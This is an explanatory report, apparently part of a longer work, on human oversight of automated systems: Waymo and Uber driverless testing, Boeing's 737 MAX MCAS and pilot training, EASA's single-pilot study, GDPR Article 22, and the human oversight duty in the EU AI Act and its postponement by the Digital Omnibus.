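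Moving the human monitor from the passenger seat to the driver's seat made the monitor more useful at high speed, when stopping in a lane can be dangerous. A monitor in the passenger seat may reassure passengers and help after a breakdown, but is a poor substitute for a driver when the car needs to swerve.

### Whether driverless cars crash less

The best case for removing the driver is Waymo's crash record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team led by Waymo researchers, compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

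Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and nine property damage claims, compared with 78. The researchers based the expected figures on Swiss Re's data from more than 500,000 claims. Waymo still had far fewer claims when they compared its cars only with recent models driven by people.

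More recently, Waymo has reported a total of more than 170 million miles and a serious-injury crash rate about 92% lower than the human rate, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

Waymo helped produce all of these figures, and its choice of benchmark affects the comparison. But the differences are too large for modest errors in the benchmark to explain. Unlike Tesla's figures for supervised driving, Waymo's also show how the software performs without constant supervision, since its remote assistants answer occasional questions and rarely have a chance to prevent a crash.

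The evidence is weaker on deaths and freeways. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 170 million miles of average driving would involve about two, too few for a reliable comparison. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began offering highway rides only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from slower roads. Crash rates also leave out near misses. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody but still endangers children.

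### Whether an empty seat is safer than an inattentive driver

Whether a test driver is worth paying for depends on how good the software is. Suppose a driver costs $20 an hour and the car averages 15 mph. Supervising a million miles then costs about $1.3 million. If immature software would crash 100 times in that distance and an often distracted driver prevents half of those crashes, each prevented crash costs about $27,000. If mature software would crash once in 5 million miles and the driver still prevents half of the crashes, each prevented crash costs about $13 million. Even a poor driver is worth keeping with the immature software, but with the mature software the money would probably save more lives elsewhere.

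Uber's software was clearly in the first group, and leaving the car empty would have been worse. But the operator's presence also helped Uber justify weaker emergency braking. A company that sends out an empty car can't count on anyone to brake for it, and can't blame someone in the driver's seat after a crash.

A permit is therefore the sounder approach if the regulator examines good evidence first and can restrict the cars later. Permits differ greatly on both points. Under an order issued in March 2018, Arizona asked companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that they met certain conditions. California asks for staged testing and a safety case, and can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died. California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars kept entering construction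 zones, before any of them had killed a worker there.

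## Airliners: pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX and the two-pilot rule

Airlines in Europe and the United States still have to put two pilots in the cockpit of every large passenger jet, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Safety also depends on whether those pilots know what to do when an automatic system fails. Boeing left pilots poorly prepared for one such failure on its 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

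### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an update of a 1967 design. The new model's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains how it worked:

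1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack. There were two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. One such movement could last about ten seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
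4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore keep MCAS pushing the nose down. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand. This fault occurred on three flights:

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
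|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered several movements, then cut the power | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Cut the power after the second movement, but apparently restored it later | Crashed, killing 157 |

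The first two flights used the same aircraft. On the first, a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next day's crew lacked the most useful information. The Ethiopian crew found the switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. MCAS pushed the nose down once more after power to the electric trim came back on.

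### How the safety assessment relied on pilots

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe, but a major hazard did not require a backup sensor. Boeing chose the lower rating because it expected pilots to notice the resulting movement and counter it promptly. It thus relied on the pilots' reaction in place of a second sensor, much as Uber relied on its test driver in place of stronger emergency braking.

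*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The committee quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, which found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents can take much longer.

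Boeing's simulator tests made the pilots' task easier than it would be in flight. The company moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that triggered MCAS. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB compared their situation to that of the Air France 447 crew, who received a series of failure messages that did not help them find the right procedure.

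Boeing had evidence that pilots might need more than four seconds to react to the fault. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". If only one pilot in 20 were that slow, a test of two pilots would have about a 10% chance of including one, so the session was a good reason to test many more pilots, including ordinary airline crews. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating, since "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

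Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing told the FAA. In the same documents, Boeing gave the failure a less severe rating on the condition that crews used teamwork and had "pilot training to recognize the runaway". All 737 pilots do learn to handle a runaway stabiliser, in which the motor won't stop, but MCAS stopped and started, and the other alarms made the failure harder to recognise.

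In December 2015, another engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers discussed both a faulty sensor and repeated activations, and concluded that no redesign was needed. The project's chief engineer, who approved MCAS, later told the committee's staff he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly.

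### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Many of Boeing's customers already flew the previous generation of 737. If their pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, those airlines would not have to pay for simulator sessions or take pilots off normal flights for them. Boeing made this a design objective and aimed for a course of 16 hours or less. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally agreed that computer training was enough and estimated that the approved course would take about two hours.

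Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

The contract shows that Boeing had a motive, and other documents link it to particular decisions. In June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have led to simulator training.

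In March 2016, Boeing programme leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

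Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote in March 2017 that if a regulator tried to require simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He talked at least one airline out of voluntary simulator training, and boasted to a colleague that such efforts saved the company "a sick amount" of money.

This is a clear case of circumvention because pilots were still responsible for correcting an MCAS failure even though most of them did not know the system existed. Simulator training might not have saved either flight if the course had also left out MCAS. But a realistic session with a faulty sensor would have let pilots experience the failure and might have shown Boeing how long ordinary crews took to respond.

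### Boeing's defence and the other causes

Boeing told the committee that its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and judged that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". It said it did not have to give the FAA the documents containing the ten-second result. Even after the first crash, it wrote that adding MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If it did, the rules allowed a manufacturer to rely on human reactions without testing them properly.

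Others shared the fault with Boeing. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*. They included reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the thin documentation, but also crew errors and a sensor miscalibration that maintenance workers missed, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, concentrates on Boeing and the FAA.

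A better-trained crew might have saved either aircraft, but both captains already had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Angle-of-attack sensors also fail fairly often. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of them failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. If a common fault causes an emergency that only a quick and well-informed crew can survive, some crew will eventually fail.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing asked for the lowest level of training on MCAS, which would only require pilots to read printed material. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA warned that the software changes might not qualify for this level.

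### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly. It also pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots must train for the failure in a simulator, which Boeing itself had recommended before the MAX returned. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

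In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. If a manufacturer counts on pilots to respond quickly to a failure, the NTSB wanted it to consider every alert the failure might set off. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to require cockpit systems that help a crew see which problem to deal with first. These recommendations apply to other airliners because Boeing used the same assumptions across all its models and the FAA's guidance allowed other manufacturers to do the same.

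### The proposal for one pilot during cruise

The day before the Lion Air crash, an extra pilot saved the same aircraft. Manufacturers have nevertheless proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly the aircraft during cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports that manufacturers see this as a possible step towards flights with only one pilot on board.

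Some airlines support relaxing the two-pilot rule, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 press release from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions. The ITF calls the proposal cost-cutting but does not estimate the savings, and there appears to be no reliable public figure.

The savings would come mainly from long flights, on which airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. If a pilot costs $250 per flight hour and an aircraft makes 400 twelve-hour flights a year, removing one pilot from each flight would save $1.2 million a year per aircraft. An airline with 50 such aircraft would save $60 million a year, before paying for any new cockpit equipment.

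There is a reasonable case for trying flights in which one pilot sleeps in another compartment during cruise. Automation already does most of the flying in that phase, and a pilot who has slept in a bed should be more alert for the landing. Airlines may already let one pilot take a short nap in the cockpit in some circumstances. But a napping pilot is within reach of the controls and a colleague can wake them in seconds, whereas a pilot asleep in another compartment needs longer to return and understand what has gone wrong. Bainbridge's warning about sudden takeovers applies both to the sleeping pilot and to one who has spent hours watching the autopilot.

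### What the European study found

EASA began a project on the proposal in 2021 and commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research whether airlines could fly as safely with one pilot during cruise as they do with two. In September 2024, researchers put pilots in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich and examined their workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and after failures. EASA describes the aim as a qualitative assessment of safety, so the experiment could not produce an accident rate.

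The final report appeared in June 2025, and EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of anyone to cross-check the pilot's work. For example, a lone pilot who enters the wrong altitude has no colleague to notice the mistake.

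Drowsiness is a greater risk with one pilot than with two. If each pilot nods off for one minute in every 1,000, and their lapses are independent, both are asleep for only one minute in a million. A lone pilot would therefore leave the controls unattended 1,000 times as often. The real difference is smaller, because two people on the same night flight tend to get tired at the same time.

Microsleeps seem to be common among European airline pilots. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey had experienced them in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. That figure may be too high, because the association represents pilots and opposes smaller crews, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond. But even if microsleeps were much less common, they would be a problem for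 a pilot flying alone.

EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further with single-pilot flights, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), so the headline's claim that the agency ruled them out is too strong. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would need systems to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. EASA therefore left manufacturers a way to reopen the question, and AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research.

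As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have changed its position. In the United States, the FAA on 29 September ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two, according to Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*.

### Why the two-pilot rule has held

An airline can't quietly remove a pilot the way Uber removed the second operator from its test cars. Inspectors, cabin crew and the remaining pilot would notice, so a company that wants a smaller crew has to ask for one openly. But Boeing could weaken pilots' preparation for an MCAS failure without anyone outside the company knowing the full extent of it, because it is much harder to check what pilots know than to count them.

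The burden of proof also differed. EASA asked whether one pilot could be as safe as two, and the proposal stalled when the evidence did not show that. With MCAS, Boeing and the FAA accepted a four-second pilot reaction time that no known study supported, and engineers who doubted the design had to persuade their colleagues to change it.

This burden can be too heavy. If airliners have one fatal accident per 5 million flights, regulators would need to see about 15 million flights with one pilot during cruise, and no fatal accidents, to be 95% confident that such flights were no more dangerous. Nobody can collect that evidence in advance, so a regulator that insisted on it could block a safe change forever. EASA's approach is more reasonable because manufacturers can work on the weaknesses EASA has identified and test their solutions in simulators.

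Public accident investigations have also helped protect the two-pilot rule. Investigators published what the MAX crews saw and did, and Congress published Boeing's internal messages. The European Cockpit Association now cites the MAX in its position paper on smaller crews as proof that commercial pressure can lead to fatal decisions in design and certification. Patients and doctors rarely have such detailed evidence about failures of medical software.

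Still, having two pilots does not guarantee safety. Both MAX aircraft that crashed had two pilots, and the rule did not ensure that the crews knew about MCAS.

### What pilots' unions stand to gain

Pilots are also unusually well organised, and smaller crews would threaten their jobs. AVweb reports that their unions welcomed EASA's pause out of concern for safety and job security. On its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF presents the cockpit as the start of a wider fight over staffing: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower."

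Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that new airliners could fly safely with two pilots. Flying has become much safer since then, which suggests that a union's warning about crew size can be wrong.

Union pressure may have influenced EASA. AFM.aero wrote that the pause followed strong opposition from unions, but that order of events is no better evidence of influence than the FDA loosening its guidance after industry complaints. EASA also published safety reasons that make sense regardless of what the unions wanted. And pilots have a stronger personal reason to care about safety than an insurer's doctors do, because they are on board if something goes wrong.

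The unions' position is weakest on future technology. In October 2024, ITF members adopted a resolution that directs the federation to oppose one-pilot cruise and any future reduction in crew requirements. The federation would therefore have to oppose a smaller crew even if a manufacturer built a cockpit that met all of EASA's conditions.

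## European law: decisions not "solely" automated and the AI Act's oversight duty

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's oldest general rule on automated decisions, has applied since 2018 and depends on the meaning of "solely". The text, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan does.

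A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The limits are tighter for decisions that use health data.

A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee use the software's output to make the decision, which is then no longer solely automated. The customer also loses the right under Article 22 to ask for a human to review the decision. Someone whose case gets a nominal review can therefore be worse off than someone whose case a company openly leaves to software.

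### What counts as human involvement

European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines revised in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A company that used batch sign-off, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would probably fail this test.

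The word "meaningful" does not appear in Article 22, and shorter official explanations sometimes omit it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". The British regulator, the ICO, lists "no human involvement" as a condition for the restriction in its page on the old UK version, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* A company that read only these pages might conclude that involving any employee is enough to avoid the restriction.

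### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber told them its decision was final.

Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found that the reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions. The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions.

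The ruling on trade secrets may be as important as the ruling on reviewers. A driver who receives a standard message cannot tell whether an employee spent an hour or a second on the case. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the evidence a company has to produce. The drivers had to sue to get an answer, and few people who lose a job or a loan will do that.

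### The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a different way of avoiding Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and sells this score to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

If the court had accepted this, perhaps neither company would have had to comply. The lender could have said that its employee made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said that the lender did. According to the National Law Review, the court instead ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

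Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave, in which a low score led to refusal in almost every case. People who bring later cases may have to prove that other scores have a similar effect.

High agreement can have more than one cause, however. Suppose a lender refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have read all 1,000 files and found good reasons to refuse 980, or they may have opened only 20. The Amsterdam court's approach would distinguish the two cases because it examined what the reviewers did. The SCHUFA test depends on the score's influence, so it could apply even if staff read every file, provided they gave the score most of the weight.

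The same reasoning could apply to medicine, for instance if hospitals almost always refused a treatment to patients with a low score from a prediction program. But the judgment concerned credit, and a doctor who examines the patient has far more independent information than a loan officer does.

### Allowing more automation openly

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 Act replaced its version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' test into statute, so a company can no longer argue that a token reviewer is enough.

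But Parliament loosened the rule in another way, by letting companies automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. The stricter limits remain mainly for sensitive information such as health data. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a later government could weaken the test without a new Act.

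The European Commission proposed a smaller step in November 2025, in a package of changes to data law. Regulators now read the "necessary for a contract" exception narrowly, so a company has difficulty relying on it if its staff could make the decision instead. The proposal would allow automated decisions under the exception even when a human could have made them. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention. The change does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

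A reasonable argument supports both reforms. A company that can automate openly has less reason to pay someone to approve decisions in name only, and its customers know that software made the decision. But a review on request helps only people who request it, and few customers of American health insurers do.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is more ambitious. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that only advise a person, so a company cannot avoid the duty by adding an employee to the process.

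High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, managing workers, pricing health insurance and sorting emergency patients. Annex I lists product safety laws. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or part of such a product, can be high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices are in this second group. A private insurer's tool for refusing claims is not clearly in either group, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing.

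The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
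- stop the system safely

An additional rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is as important as the number of people. If a system produced 100 false matches and each reviewer caught 60% of them, one reviewer would miss 40. Two reviewers who made independent mistakes would let 16 through, but if the second repeated the first one's judgement, 40 would still get through.

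This is the only rule in Article 14 that sets a number of people, and it has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Those are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

### What the Act leaves unmeasured

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it remains free to organise its own staff. The provider designs the oversight tools and the deployer supplies the people who use them. The Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time for each case.

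Suppose a provider instructs hospitals to have a doctor review every output, and a hospital assigns a qualified doctor but allows ten seconds per case. The provider can say that its design made oversight possible, and the hospital can say that it appointed someone competent. A regulator could reply that "necessary support" includes enough time. That is a sensible reading, but the regulator might have to defend it in court.

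The Act requires providers to state how accurate their software is, but not to measure how many of its errors the overseer catches. Like the FDA's review criterion, Article 14 mainly concerns what the product allows a person to do. The duty on automation bias is particularly modest because it concerns awareness, and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

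Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI, including on human oversight. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

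### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the duty

Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025). Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed over Annex I (Mondaq, 2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

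The amendments appear to leave the wording of Article 14 alone. The legal position in early December 2026 is:

| Area | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force, with a proposed change pending |
| Oversight duty for the uses in Annex III | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duty for medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028, unless a separate reform removes it |
| Machinery | Outside the direct duty, with matching product rules due by 2 August 2028 |
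| Cars and aircraft | Outside the direct duty since the Act began |

The case for delay was strong. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise companies. Firms would have had to guess what effective oversight meant, pay to implement it and perhaps redo the work once a standard appeared. But the delay also makes people affected by these systems wait up to 16 months longer for this protection.

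Some high-risk systems may stay exempt for much longer, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore rush a product to market just before the deadline. It might also hesitate to redesign a poor interface for reviewers, since a significant change would bring the whole system under the Act. Most AI software changes often, which should limit how long the exemption lasts.

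### Narrower definitions and softer training duties

The Omnibus also narrowed the Act's coverage, because legislators decided that the old definition of "safety component" was too broad. AI built into a product can be high-risk if it is such a component. It now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency are excluded. The exclusion is sensible for a program that saves electricity, but the provider states the purpose, much as a device maker states the intended use in the United States, and has a financial reason to describe a borderline feature as assistance.

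Another amendment relaxes the training duty. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need trained overseers under Article 26 once the postponed duties apply.

The law's own text partly documents commercial pressure. The legislators write that "experience shared by stakeholders" led them to soften the training duty, and they cite the burden on smaller companies. The Commission had proposed replacing the companies' training duty with encouragement from governments and abolishing public registration for Annex III systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The legislators instead kept a weaker training duty and a shorter registration form.

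### The proposal to move medical devices

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of its Annex I. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers are supposed to add similar requirements over time to the rules that already govern each industry. Tesla's driver assistance in Europe therefore has to satisfy UN Regulation 171, not the human oversight duty in Article 14.

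The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices in Section A. But in December 2025 the Commission had proposed a reform of medical device law that would move devices to Section B too. Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text in the position it adopted on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

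Device makers object to proving the safety of one product under two laws. Most makers of higher-risk devices already need an independent body to assess their products, and a second set of documents costs money and can delay a useful device. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a November 2026 conference made a similar call for a simpler framework.

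The duplication argument is weaker for human oversight than for general quality management, because European device law requires makers to reduce errors in use but has no counterpart to Article 14's explicit duty on automation bias. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the AI Act complements product safety laws "without duplicating them". They also let the Commission exempt Section A products from individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people equally well. This could remove real duplication while keeping devices under the Act, but companies would have to wait for the Commission to use the power.

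The Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law that reflect the provider's duties, including the Article 14 duty to make human oversight possible. The provisions it must copy do not include Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign a competent overseer with enough support. If lawmakers used the same list for medical devices, manufacturers would still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals would no longer have an EU duty to staff it properly. National health or employment law might cover some of the gap.

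### Who objects

The most visible critic of the device proposal is TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies. In September it warned against a "sector exit" from the AI Act (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). On the day of the committee vote, it said that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Both TÜV-Verband's members, who earn money from such tests, and device makers, who would benefit commercially from dropping them, have a financial interest in the outcome.

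Shortly before the Commission published the wider package of proposals in November 2025, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions urged it to stop, arguing that the changes would roll back digital rights. Several changes do reduce protection, but the delay was easier to defend than the narrower definitions because the standards were missing.

Others think the EU did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU postponed the problem without solving it. That criticism is fair for Article 14, because companies will face the same duty in 2027 and 2028, and there is still no agreed way to show that a human overseer catches errors.

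The full Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the device reform. If they don't do so in time, medical devices will come under Article 14 on 2 August 2028.
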